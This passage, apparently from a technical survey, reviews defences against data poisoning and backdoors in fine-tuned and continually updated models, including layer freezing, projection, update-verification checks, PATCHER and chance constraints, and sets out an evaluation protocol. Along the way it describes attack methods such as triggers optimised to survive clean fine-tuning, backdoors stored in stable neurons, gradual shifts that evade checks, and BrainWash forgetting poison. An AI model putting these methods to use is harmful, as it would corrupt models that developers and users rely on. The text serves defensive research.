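The safety methods assume that safe behaviour occupies directions a developer can find and protect. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, also from ICLR 2026, disputes this, arguing that safety behaviour isn't concentrated in linear subspaces that can be separated from general learning. If that is right, a projection tight enough to protect safety through the weights must also remove useful learning. GuardSpace's good accuracy doesn't necessarily contradict this, because GuardSpace protects the responses to a list of inputs and doesn't need to locate safety in the weights.

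Protecting the part of a model where a behaviour is located may not be enough to preserve that behaviour. Lee and colleagues found the layers at which restoring a damaged model's internal state brought refusal back, then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, this froze 18 of the 32 layers. Refusal was still close to zero on all six models they tested after training on 100 harmful examples. The update had moved into the remaining layers. As they froze more of Llama, the update's total length fell to as little as 55% of its length in the unrestricted attack, but the average change in each unfrozen matrix rose to as much as 157% of its unrestricted size. A separate safety classifier did rate the frozen models' answers as less harmful, so freezing had some effect.

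Freezing worked much better against light contamination. The team fine-tuned Llama on 100 examples, a mix of harmful ones and ordinary instructions, and measured refusal with and without the frozen layers.

| Harmful share | Refusal, all layers free | Refusal, 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% |

The frozen model still learned most of the ordinary task at every share of harmful data. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can protect a customer whose data is slightly harmful by accident, but not one who chooses the harmful share. Freezing particular layers blocks some directions but leaves millions open, so enough poison still produces the same behaviour by moving the weights in those directions. Polly's constraint blocks all but 128 directions, which leaves fewer alternatives for poison but also rules out more legitimate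 tasks.

Repairing an adapter after training may only stop the backdoor from responding, rather than remove it. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) examines this for projection applied to backdoored LoRA adapters. After each of one to six rounds of projection, two passes over five poisoned examples brought attack success back to 100%. This doesn't show that the backdoor had survived, because the same two passes also planted it in a clean model with 100% success. To distinguish a hidden backdoor from a new one, a test of this kind has to use too little retraining for a clean model to learn the backdoor.

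### Choosing which directions to allow

The choice of method depends mostly on what the developer has. Polly's method needs a large pool of adapters for the same base model and suits a series of similar tasks, such as classifiers for different products. Before relying on it, the developer can take a few trusted datasets that weren't used to build the pool and train on each with and without the constraint. If the constrained model does much worse, the pool doesn't cover that kind of task. GuardSpace and Safe LoRA protect little besides refusals. GuardSpace needs only a few hundred harmful prompts and control of the training run, while Safe LoRA needs the base and aligned weights but no control of training.

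Any projection is also worth comparing with simply shrinking the full update to the same length as the projected one, on both the planted behaviour and the useful task. Shrinking is very easy to try, and if it works as well, the developer can drop the subspace and use a simpler anchor. If projection works better, a limit on the update's length can still be worth adding, because a subspace restricts only the update's direction.

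## Updating a model on one dataset after another

Developers often update the same model many times as new data arrive, and each finished model becomes the anchor for the next update. If poisoned data gets past the defence once, its effect becomes part of the next anchor, and the penalty then helps to preserve that effect.

Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on a sequence of datasets, usually without keeping the earlier ones. Its main problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys what the model learned before. Two common remedies are regularisation, which includes weight penalties such as EWC, and replay, which mixes stored or generated examples of old data into the new data.

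Chat models are also updated in stages. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, describe supervised fine-tuning followed by training on human preferences, with each stage using different and possibly untrusted data sources. They say that earlier work studied attacks on each stage but neglected the possibility of several attackers.

### How poison carries over

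In the one-weight model with a right answer of 1 and λ = 4, one poisoned dataset with a mean of 6 moves the weight from 1 to 2. If the following datasets are clean and each update is anchored to the previous model, the weight then falls to 1.8, 1.64 and 1.51. Without a penalty, it would have jumped to 6 and returned to 1 at the next update. The errors from the poisoned update onward add up to 5 in both cases, so the penalty spreads the same total error over more versions. This still helps if harm grows with the square of the error, because the sum of the squared errors falls from 25 to 2.8.

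A backdoor does not fade in this way, because clean data barely affect the weight that responds to the trigger. Suppose 1% of each dataset is poisoned and λ = 0.05, so the first update moves that weight 17% of the way to the attacker's value. If the anchor is always the original model, the weight stays at 17%. If the anchor is the last model, each new poisoned dataset moves the weight 17% of the remaining distance, so it is 60% of the way there after five and 84% after ten. Clean datasets in between leave it almost unchanged. Always anchoring to the original model prevents this build-up, but it also stops the model from accumulating legitimate knowledge across updates.

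### A theory of repeated poisoning

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse which attacks a chain of anchored updates can withstand. After dataset t, which has nₜ examples, the new weights wₜ are those that minimise

(1/nₜ) · Σ ℓ(w, z) + ½ · (w − wₜ₋₁)ᵀ Hₜ (w − wₜ₋₁)

Here z is an example from the new dataset. The formula is the earlier anchored objective, with the previous weights as the anchor and a regularisation matrix Hₜ in place of λ. The matrix sets the strength of the penalty in each direction. If Hₜ is λ times the identity matrix, the penalty is equally strong in every direction. If Hₜ is diagonal, each weight has its own penalty strength, as in EWC. If Hₜ is infinitely large, the weights stay at their previous values.

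Hu and Duan describe an attack on a sequence of T datasets by three measures.

- **How many datasets it reaches.** An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned datasets, K, grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if K stays fixed however long the sequence gets.
- **How large it is.** M limits the average squared size of the changes to one dataset. An attack is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
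- **Whether it shifts the average.** Adding 2 to every label shifts the average. Adding 2 or −2 at random does not.

They call an attack defensible if the model's error provably falls to zero as the number of datasets grows.

| Datasets reached | Size | Shifts the average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee is possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee is possible |
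| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Error falls to zero if the developer checks each update |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Error falls to zero, and a suitable Hₜ speeds this up |

These categories describe what happens as T grows, so a single run with 10 poisoned datasets out of 100 could come from either a frequent or an infrequent attack.

### Why no penalty stops frequent shifts

The proof for frequent shifting attacks needs only one weight. Suppose the attacker adds the same amount Δ to the labels in every dataset, and let cₜ be the share of the old weight that update t keeps. In the one-weight model, cₜ is λ/(1 + λ). The expected error after T updates is

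Δ + c₁c₂…c_T · (initial error − Δ)

If the product of the shares falls to zero, the starting point no longer affects the model and the error becomes Δ. If the product stays above zero, some of the initial error remains even when all the data are clean. So any penalty weak enough to let the model learn the true value from clean data also lets it learn the attacker's value from poisoned data. With a true value of 1 and Δ = 2, the poisoned datasets look exactly like clean datasets with a true value of 3.

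The damage can be small even when the theorem applies. If the attacker shifts only 10% of the datasets by 2 and the model averages all of them equally, the final error is 0.2. That counts as a failure because the error never reaches zero, but many applications could tolerate it. The theorem also covers only methods that follow the update rule above. Hu and Duan's framework doesn't include outside evidence about whether the true value is 1 or 3, which a developer with a trusted set has.

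The other impossible case is frequent, unbounded noise that doesn't shift the average. Averaging T datasets reduces the variance of independent noise from M to M/T at best. If M grows as fast as T, the error never disappears. This case is less worrying in practice, because a limit on the range of valid labels also limits M.

### Telling an attack from a recovery

Even if attacks are rare, a developer can't always identify and reject poisoned datasets by looking for unusually large updates. Suppose poison moves a model from 1 to 5, and the next clean dataset moves it back to 1. Both updates have size 4, so a developer who sees only the sizes can't tell which was the attack, and rejecting the second would keep the poison's effect. Hu and Duan call this the attribution dilemma.

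Their solution, task-to-task verification, compares two successive updates in a way that removes the influence of everything before them.

1. Train on the new dataset to get wₜ.
2. Take the two latest updates, wₜ − wₜ₋₁ and wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂.
3. Multiply each update by its own matrix and subtract the second result from the first. The matrices depend on the penalties and on the curvature of the loss on the two datasets, and the method chooses them so that the contribution of wₜ₋₂ cancels out.
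4. Use the length of what remains as the score. It depends on how much the two datasets disagree and on any poison in either of them.
5. Compare the score with the average of recent scores. If it is several times larger, discard both wₜ and wₜ₋₁ and go back to wₜ₋₂. Otherwise, keep the new model.

With one weight and a squared loss, the calculation simplifies to

score = |(1 + λₜ)(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − λₜ₋₁(wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂)|

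which equals the difference between the means of the two datasets. The table shows the scores for λ = 1 when the third dataset is poisoned and the developer doesn't act on the warning.

| Dataset | Mean of the data | Weight after the update | Size of the update | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, clean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, poisoned | 9 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 4, clean | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 5, clean | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
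| 6, clean | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The model is still recovering at datasets 5 and 6, so its updates are larger than normal. The score has already returned to zero by then, so an earlier attack doesn't cause further alarms.

The table also shows why the method discards two models. The score is 8 whether the poison is in the newer or the older dataset of the pair. Discarding only the newer model would work at dataset 3 but would keep the poison at dataset 4. The older dataset can be the poisoned one if, for example, it was the first and there was nothing to compare it with. The drawback is that the method can discard a clean dataset along with the poisoned one, and after a false alarm it discards two clean ones.

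An attacker who can poison several datasets in a row might also get around the check. In the one-weight model, if the attacker shifts them by 1, 2, 3 and so on, neighbouring datasets never differ by more than 1. A sudden but lasting shift, whether from poisoning or a real change, sets off the check when it starts, but the later datasets agree with one another and pass.

### What the guarantee says

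Hu and Duan prove that, with this check, the average squared distance between the final weights and the true ones is at most proportional to

K²/(εT)

where ε is the accepted chance of any false alarm during the whole sequence. The proof replaces the comparison with recent scores by a fixed formula for the threshold, which lets through poison of a size proportional to √(T/ε). Each dataset has a weight of roughly 1/T in the final model, so K undetected attacks can together move it by about K/√(εT). Squaring this gives the bound.

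With three poisoned datasets, increasing T from 100 to 400 cuts K²/T from 0.09 to 0.02. If the attacker instead poisons the same proportion of datasets, 12 of the 400, K²/T rises to 0.36. The bound is therefore useful only when attacks stay rare as the sequence grows.

The threshold in the proof is also very lenient, at √(T/ε) times the typical clean score, which is 45 times for 100 datasets and a 5% chance of a false alarm. It has to be this high because the proof allows noise of almost any shape. If the noise follows a bell curve, about 3.5 times the typical score is enough in the one-weight model. Hu and Duan prove a tighter threshold for noise of this kind.

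The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The model is a linear regression.
- The attacker changes only the labels, not the inputs.
- All datasets share the same true weights.
- The noise in the labels has the same known variance throughout.
- A fixed share of the datasets contains information about each direction.

The assumption that all the datasets share one truth is probably the most restrictive for a developer who updates a model because the world changes. The proof uses a penalty that grows with every dataset, which makes the model an average of all the data so far. If the true value changes from 1 to 3 after 100 datasets, the model's weight reaches only 2 after another 100.

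### Strengthening the most sensitive directions

Checking each update is useless when nearly every dataset contains poison, because the developer would have to discard nearly all the datasets. Hu and Duan's second defence accepts every dataset and varies the strength of the penalty by direction. It is meant for frequent, bounded poison that doesn't shift the average. Such poison averages out eventually, but an attacker can slow this by putting all the noise where it moves the weights most.

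The most sensitive directions are usually those in which the data vary least, because the model has little information there to outweigh the noise. The defence treats the choice of Hₜ as a game. It finds the most harmful attack for each possible Hₜ, then picks the Hₜ for which that attack does the least harm. The solution raises the penalty in the sensitive directions until an attack on any of them would do the same damage.

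A calculation with two directions shows the effect. The new dataset contains 100 units of information about one direction and 1 unit about the other. The starting squared error is 1 in each direction, the ordinary noise has variance 1, and the attacker can add noise with variance 10. The middle column uses the penalty that would be best without an attack.

| | Best penalty without an attack | Hu and Duan's penalty |
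|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the new data, well-covered direction | 99% | 97% |
| Movement towards the new data, poorly covered direction | 50% | 10% |
| Squared error after the update, no attack | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Squared error after the update, worst attack | 3.01 | 0.93 |

The defence cuts the worst-case error by more than two thirds, mostly because the model learns very little in the poorly covered direction. Without an attack, this limited learning makes the error 64% higher.

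EWC does roughly the opposite, so this defence may resist backdoor triggers in low-variance directions better than EWC would. But Hu and Duan derived it for noise that averages zero, and a backdoor pushes the same way every time.

The paper compares the defence with an EWC-like penalty in a special case where the set of sensitive directions stays the same over time. The effect of the attack falls in proportion to 1/T under both, but the constant is smaller with the defence because the single weakest direction no longer determines the damage.

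### What the experiments found

Hu and Duan tested the check for rare attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes. They split each collection's 50,000 training images into 100 datasets of 500 and poisoned 10 randomly chosen datasets. For CIFAR-100 they trained only a linear layer on top of the features of a pretrained vision transformer, a type of image network. For CIFAR-10 they trained a small convolutional network from scratch. They compared three methods: EWC combined with the check, EWC alone, and iCaRL, a replay method that stores a few examples of each class.

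The check found all ten attacks on both collections. On CIFAR-100, the model trained with the check stayed close in accuracy to one trained without an attack, while EWC alone and iCaRL learned more slowly. The CIFAR-100 attacks produced clear peaks in the scores but left accuracy fairly stable, so accuracy alone would not have revealed them. The network trained from scratch was less stable under attack, which Hu and Duan attribute to its lack of pretrained features.

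The CIFAR-100 attack was easy to detect. It added 10 to all 768 features of every image in a poisoned dataset, and a simple check of average feature values might also have caught it. The results are encouraging for the method but don't confirm the theorem, because the experiments differ from the theory. They altered inputs instead of labels and used classification instead of regression. On CIFAR-10, the program discarded only the newest model after an alarm, not two. An alarm went off if a score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five, far below the threshold used in the proof.

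In the test of frequent attacks, the attacker could alter every CIFAR-100 dataset, but only slightly. The total squared change was at most 2,000 per dataset, compared with about 38 million in each dataset of the rare attack. Hu and Duan's published curves show that models trained with their direction-specific penalty learned faster and lost less accuracy than those trained with EWC or iCaRL. The penalty also reduced error faster than an EWC-like penalty in simulated linear regressions with eight weights and ten datasets.

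When attacks were rare, the replay method iCaRL did better than EWC, a regularisation method. Hu and Duan explain that iCaRL's stored clean examples kept pulling the model back. When attacks were frequent, iCaRL did much worse than the regularised methods. Hu and Duan attribute this to its lack of a weight penalty, which left the model more sensitive to the attacker's noise. Another likely reason is that an attacker who reaches every dataset also reaches the stored examples. Stored examples are therefore most useful if they come from data the developer has verified. The experiment didn't test replay with a weight penalty.

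### Poison that makes a model forget

An attacker can also use a new dataset to erase what a model learned from earlier ones. In *BrainWash*, Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023) did this to models trained with any of five regularisation methods, including EWC. The attacker has the current model's weights and the next dataset but no earlier data, and doesn't know which regularisation method the developer uses or how strongly it is applied. The attack first reconstructs rough versions of the old training images from the model. It then adds noise to every image in the new dataset, choosing the noise so that ordinary training on the altered images will increase the loss on the reconstructed ones.

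The table shows the results for EWC when the noise could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range. Each cell gives the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points, followed by accuracy on the newest task. The cautious attacker, unlike the reckless one, tries to preserve accuracy on the newest task.

| Images | Clean | Random noise | Cautious attacker | Reckless attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
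| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 5.2 / 68.3% | 12.2 / 57.5% | 24.7 / 42.2% | 29.1 / 25.5% |
| miniImageNet, 10 tasks | 3.9 / 56.8% | 14.6 / 58.0% | 27.9 / 32.2% | 34.4 / 22.5% |
| tinyImageNet, 20 tasks | 0.4 / 53.0% | 7.3 / 44.6% | 28.4 / 11.6% | 25.9 / 16.2% |

Even the cautious attacker greatly reduced accuracy on the newest task, so a developer who tests each update on clean examples would probably notice. The cautious attack on CIFAR-100 was harder to spot when noise was limited to 10% of the range. It lowered accuracy on earlier tasks by 9.5 points and left accuracy on the newest at 58.8%.

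Abbasi and colleagues trained EWC on CIFAR-100 with a range of values of λ and found that larger values slightly reduced the forgetting but substantially lowered overall accuracy. The attack is infrequent in Hu and Duan's terms, with one poisoned dataset in ten or twenty. Their check might therefore catch it, but they didn't test it on this kind of poison.

Other attacks make the model forget a chosen task. In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (2022), Han, Choi and colleagues damaged performance on one chosen task under EWC and a similar method, using variants of the MNIST handwritten digits. They point out that a developer who no longer has the old data can't track performance on old tasks. *PACOL* (2023) reports that flipped labels do significantly more damage in continual learning than in ordinary training, and that adding a few old-task examples to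 later datasets can cause serious forgetting.

Standard filters may not help much here. According to *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025), most assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned. In the main *BrainWash* experiments, the attacker altered every image in the newest dataset, so a filter that looks for unusual examples would have no clean majority to compare them with.

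### Backdoors in a sequence of updates

Hu and Duan's theory covers general damage, measured by a model's average error. It gives no guarantee against backdoors, which can leave that error almost unchanged.

In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) planted a backdoor in a network trained with EWC on five tasks in sequence. They stamped a small grey square on 1% of the training images in some of the later tasks and gave those images a false label. They tested the model on the first task, whose training data had been clean. One version of the experiment used all ten digits with the pixels rearranged differently for each task, and the other split the digits into five pairs. The table shows accuracy on first-task images with the square, calculated from the published averages over images with and without it.

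| Poisoned tasks | Rearranged digits | Pairs of digits |
|---|---|---|
| The last one | 85% | 54% |
| The last two | 83% | 54% |
| The last four | 39% | 54% |

Accuracy on images without the square stayed between 96% and 99%. For the rearranged digits, poisoning more tasks eventually made the backdoor much stronger, which is consistent with the accumulation argument. For the pairs, a single poisoned task reduced accuracy almost to the level of guessing. Umer and Polikar (2022) later extended the attack to generative replay, harder image collections and triggers that people can't see, in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*.

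Umer and colleagues argue that EWC preserves the attacker's false information just as it preserves real knowledge. Their 2020 experiments don't fully test this, because the last task was poisoned in every case, with no clean update after it. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, tested what happens after later updates. They planted three common kinds of backdoor in the first of five tasks and trained the model with a method that anchors its outputs on new data to those of its previous version. All three backdoors stopped working after two or three further tasks.

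They then designed backdoors to last. In one test with replay, they used EWC's importance measure to select 200 neurons that mattered to the first task. Over four more tasks, the weights of these neurons changed by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons. A backdoor stored in such stable neurons can survive later training. Regularisation may give an attacker more of them, because weights changed less overall under EWC (an average variation of 3.93) than under a replay method (9.52). However, these attacks need more than poisoned data, since the attacker must either tamper with the code that computes the loss or control the training of one task.

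A similar attack works on language models. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who controls a model before its release, then fine-tuned the model on clean data. The attack searches for trigger words that make learning the backdoor change the model in a similar direction to learning the normal task, so that clean training reinforces the backdoor. After clean fine-tuning on film reviews, an ordinary trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 70%, while the optimised trigger's stayed at 100%. Cui and colleagues also report that methods designed to reduce forgetting help the backdoor survive.

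Researchers have begun working on defences against backdoors in continual learning. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) considers a learner that may receive some poisoned examples in every dataset and can't go back to earlier data. The learner must retain old knowledge and learn each new task without learning the planted pattern.

### Managing a series of updates

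A developer who updates a model regularly should keep older versions as well as the last two. Hu and Duan's check assumes that an attack shows up within one dataset of its arrival, but someone might discover a backdoor only after many updates. The simplest way to recover is then to return to a version from before the attack and repeat the updates without the poisoned dataset, so the developer also needs to keep the later datasets.

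It makes sense to measure each new model's distance from an old trusted version as well as from the previous one, because a slow drift can look harmless at every step and still add up to a large change. If the distance is unusually large, the developer should examine the model more closely before using it as the next anchor.

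## Testing whether the defence works and what it costs

A low attack success rate after anchored training can mean that the anchor worked, that the attack was too weak in the first place, or that the model learned very little of anything. To find out which, a developer has to train several models and compare them. The test runs in this order:

1. Choose a harmless trigger and planted response, and write the test questions, before any training.
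2. Train the models in the next table, each with several random seeds.
3. Check that the attack works without a defence. If it doesn't, change the poison or the training settings until it does.
4. Measure attack success, and how much legitimate learning the constraint blocks.
5. Repeat with different amounts of poison and different training settings.
6. Have people who know the defence attack it.
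7. Train the defended model further without the constraint and test it again.

### The models to compare

| Model | Training data | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | None | None |
| Clean | Clean | None |
| Clean, defended | Clean | Yes |
| Poisoned | Clean plus poison | None |
| Poisoned, defended | Clean plus poison | Yes |
| Shrunk | Clean plus poison | None, but the finished update is scaled down |

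All the training runs should use the same clean examples, settings and seeds. The clean datasets should contain harmless extra examples in place of the poison, so that every dataset is the same size.

The shrunk model needs no further training. The developer scales each weight matrix's update in the poisoned model to the length of the same matrix's update in the defended model. If ordinary training moved a matrix by 10 and defended training moved it by 2, the shrunk model keeps a fifth of the original change.

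| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean | Whether the attack works at all |
| Poisoned, with and without the defence | How much the defence reduces the attack |
| Clean, with and without the defence | What the defence costs when nobody attacks |
| Defended, with and without poison | What harm still gets through |
| Clean and untouched | How much there was to learn |
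| Poisoned, defended and shrunk | Whether the defence does more than keep the update small |

Testing the untouched model as well shows how much of the benefit of training is lost to the defence. If the untouched model scores 40% on a task, the model trained on clean data without the defence scores 80%, and the model trained on clean data with it scores 70%, the defence has removed 10 of the 40 points that training could add, or a quarter.

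The shrunk model matters because shrinking sometimes works as well as a more elaborate method, as Lee and colleagues found for projection against adaptive attackers. But two updates of equal length may not be equally useful, so it is also worth scaling the poisoned update until its clean accuracy matches the defended model's, then comparing attack success.

### What to measure

The developer should count how often the model gives the planted response, both with and without the trigger. The best way to measure clean accuracy is to score the text that the model writes. Lee and colleagues repaired nine adapters trained on a mix of harmful and ordinary examples. On average, the repaired adapters kept 98% of their gain in the likelihood of the reference answers, but only 28% of their gain in how closely the model's own answers matched them.

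A test of refusals should include harmless requests. One repair in the same study brought refusal of harmful prompts back to 98%, but the repaired model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, whereas the original model had refused none of them.

Two further tests show whether the model can still learn. The first is a task far from the anchor's prior knowledge, such as the redefined arithmetic symbols that a KL penalty kept a model from learning. For the second, the developer can collect 200 rare, verified facts that the untouched model can't recall, put each into the training data as often as the poison appears, and test the trained model on them in new wording. If the defended model doesn't respond to the trigger but has learned none of the facts, the constraint has blocked everything rare. Another set should contain rare facts that the untouched model can recall, because ordinary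 training may erase some of these and an anchor should help to preserve them.

### Varying the poison

A single test at one level of poison says little about other levels. The share of poison, the number of poisoned examples, their repetition and the length of training can each affect the result, so the developer should vary them in separate runs. This is one possible set:

| Change | Total examples | Different poisoned examples | Copies of each | Passes | Share of poison | Times training uses poison |
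|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10,000 | 50 | 1 | 4 | 0.5% | 200 |
| Lower share | 100,000 | 50 | 1 | 4 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Higher count | 100,000 | 500 | 1 | 4 | 0.5% | 2,000 |
| More repetition | 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0.5% | 200 |
| Longer training | 10,000 | 50 | 1 | 20 | 0.5% | 1,000 |

The last column is the share multiplied by the total number of examples processed, so a run that changes the share must also change at least one of the other two. In the second row, for instance, training takes ten times as many steps.

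The simple models in earlier sections predict a different pattern for each defence. With a weight penalty and a fixed λ, the results should depend mainly on the share. With clipping, they should depend mainly on the value in the last column. With an output penalty, they should depend on neither once training has run long enough. If the results don't fit the predicted pattern, the developer shouldn't use the formulas to extrapolate to other amounts of poison.

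Training length alone can reverse a conclusion about whether a defence works. Lee and colleagues deleted the two strongest directions of a harmful update. Refusal returned to 85% when the model had trained for one pass over 100 harmful examples, but only to 34% after eight passes.

### How much the training settings matter

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which prepares a model before release so that later harmful fine-tuning does less damage. It changes the starting model and leaves later training unrestricted, so it isn't an anchor. But the paper reports tests under an unusually wide range of training settings.

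PATCHER repeats a two-part cycle 15 times. The program first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the real model for 1,000 steps to minimise

½ · L_safe(θ + δ) + ½ · L_safe(θ)

where L_safe is the loss on safe answers. The model therefore learns to answer safely both with its own weights and with the simulated attack added to them. Reusing one δ for 1,000 steps avoids the cost of simulating a new attack at every step.

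To test the method, the team fine-tuned all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model then fulfilled, averaged over three sets of prompts. The middle column gives the results for a model that had ordinary safety training instead of PATCHER.

| Settings during the attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
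|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimiser, learning rate 0.00001 | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Learning rate 0.00002 | 57.3% | 44.7% |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| RMSProp optimiser | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| Muon optimiser | 7.1% | 4.0% |

Doubling the learning rate more than doubled the attack's success against PATCHER and removed most of PATCHER's advantage. With Muon, the attack hardly worked against either model, so the 4.0% isn't evidence that the defence works. The first row averages five runs, but the study doesn't report the spread between runs for the other rows.

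The same thing happened with LoRA. At the lowest learning rate and rank 32, attack success was 1.3% after ordinary safety training and 0.7% with PATCHER. At five times that learning rate, the figures were 67.5% and 61.0%. A developer who tested only the PATCHER model at the lower learning rate would have seen an almost perfect defence.

Comparison with an undefended model also helps show whether a defence lowers accuracy. The PATCHER model scored 29.6% on mathematics after full fine-tuning but 16.6% after LoRA at rank 32. The PATCHER paper suggests that training a model to resist small weight changes makes LoRA less effective. But the undefended model, which had ordinary safety training, scored 16.0% under the same LoRA settings, so PATCHER may not be the cause of the low score.

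The team also varied the share of harmful examples. Averaged over all the shares, PATCHER cut attack success by 44% to 59%, depending on the set of prompts. The benefit was clearest when 5% to 50% of the data were harmful, a range well above the shares in most backdoor attacks. The benefit weakened as the fine-tuning dataset grew.

An outsider who downloads an open model can choose training settings that break the defence. A developer who runs the training controls the settings, but should test the defence with the exact settings they will use and retest it after changing the learning rate or optimiser.

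PATCHER's measured benefit depended on which language model graded the answers. Qwen3-Max graded them for the figures above, and by its grades PATCHER cut attack success by 59% at the default settings. When four other models graded answers from the same experiment, the reduction was between 22% and 27%.

### When average safety hides the bad cases

A limit on the average loss can't distinguish a small change in every answer from a large change in a few. Suppose a developer checks 100 safe answers after fine-tuning and finds that the average loss has risen by 0.05. Every answer may have become about 5% less likely, or 95 answers may be unchanged while the loss on the other five rose by 1, making each of those five only 37% as likely as before.

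Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the number of bad cases instead. For each safe answer i, they define Δᵢ as its loss under the new model minus its loss under the reference model. Their constraint is

(share of safe answers with Δᵢ > τ) ≤ α

where τ is the largest acceptable increase and α is the share of answers allowed to exceed it. They call this a chance constraint. In the main experiments, τ was 0.1 and α was 0.05.

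Gradient descent can't work with a count, which jumps from one value to another, so the program replaces it with a smooth upper estimate:

average of max(1 + β(Δᵢ − τ), 0) ≤ α

At each step, the program estimates whether this condition will still hold after the ordinary update. If so, it makes that update; otherwise, it applies the smallest correction needed to meet the condition according to the estimate. The estimate is inexact because it comes from a batch of ten safe answers, and the extra calculation roughly doubles the training time.

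With the study's settings, β = 10 and τ = 0.1, the expression inside the maximum simplifies to 10Δᵢ. The condition then limits the average increase in loss to 0.005, counting every decrease as zero so that improvements on easy examples can't cancel out damage elsewhere. This is stricter than the stated goal. If every damaged answer's loss rises by 1, only 0.5% of answers can be damaged, rather than the intended 5%. The study doesn't compare the method with an equally strict limit on the ordinary average, so the method's success may come partly from strictness.

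Entesari and Fazlyab tested three models with between 4 and 9 billion parameters. They first trained each on 5,000 safe answers, and the result served as the reference model. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 1,000 examples for 20 passes, using three random seeds. In the main test, half the examples were harmful questions and answers, and the rest taught a task such as judging film reviews or solving school mathematics problems. A classifier checked the answers to 700 new harmful prompts. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-4B:

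| Method | Harmful answers, film reviews | Accuracy, film reviews | Harmful answers, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| No defence | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Vaccine | 68.8% | 96.3% | 69.7% | 37.8% |
| Booster | 66.5% | 94.3% | 71.5% | 42.7% |
| Lisa | 48.9% | 96.8% | 53.2% | 29.0% |
| SaLoRA | 54.0% | 97.5% | 65.6% | 65.5% |
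| SafeGrad | 44.5% | 96.7% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Safe LoRA | 36.3% | 95.2% | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| *AsFT* | 37.1% | 95.2% | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| Chance constraint | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Vaccine and Booster prepare the model before fine-tuning. At each step of fine-tuning, SaLoRA removes a safety-related direction from the gradient, and SafeGrad removes the part of the gradient that conflicts with a KL penalty.

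The chance constraint kept the rate of harmful answers close to the reference model's on both tasks. Compared with no defence, it lowered accuracy by under two points on film reviews but by 37 points on mathematics. The reference model was already accurate on reviews and had little left to learn, so a test on reviews alone would have missed most of this loss. Safe LoRA and *AsFT* kept the rate of harmful answers about as low, but their models solved fewer mathematics problems than the reference model.

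The classifier also gave each answer a probability of being harmful, and these probabilities show how an average can mislead. After training on film reviews, the median for *AsFT* was 0.287, slightly better than the reference model's 0.296. But its 90th percentile, which a tenth of the answers exceeded, was worse, at 0.774 compared with 0.738. Under the chance constraint, the 90th percentile was 0.726. The 99th was still 0.947, close to the reference model's 0.961, so the constraint preserved the reference model's worst answers along with its good ones.

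A bad reference can make a defence look successful. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on the safe answers raised the share of harmful answers from 55.3% to 78.6%. The chance constraint then kept that share between 77.6% and 79.4%, close to the reference but far worse than the original model. If the developer prepares the anchor with extra training, the comparison should also include the model before that training.

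Setting α = 0.05 limits the loss on recorded answers, but it does not mean that at most 5% of the model's answers to new prompts will be harmful. When Entesari and Fazlyab varied α from 0.01 to 0.2, the share of harmful answers stayed between 30% and 32%.

Another test varied the harmful share from 5% to 50% of the data. In models trained on film reviews, harmful answers rose from 42.5% to 54.6% without a defence, but only from 31.1% to 34.0% with the constraint. Because the dataset always had 1,000 examples, the number of harmful ones rose from 50 to 500 while the number of clean ones fell from 950 to 500, so the results can't separate the effect of share from that of count. None of these tests used a trigger, so they don't cover backdoors.

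To check the worst case, a developer can report the 90th and 99th percentiles and the worst result among groups of prompts, such as those that share a topic or language.

### How many prompts and how many runs

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For 50 prompts without a failure, the bound is 5.8%, so a perfect score on a test of that size can't rule out a backdoor that works in 5% of attempts.

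| Failures seen | Prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

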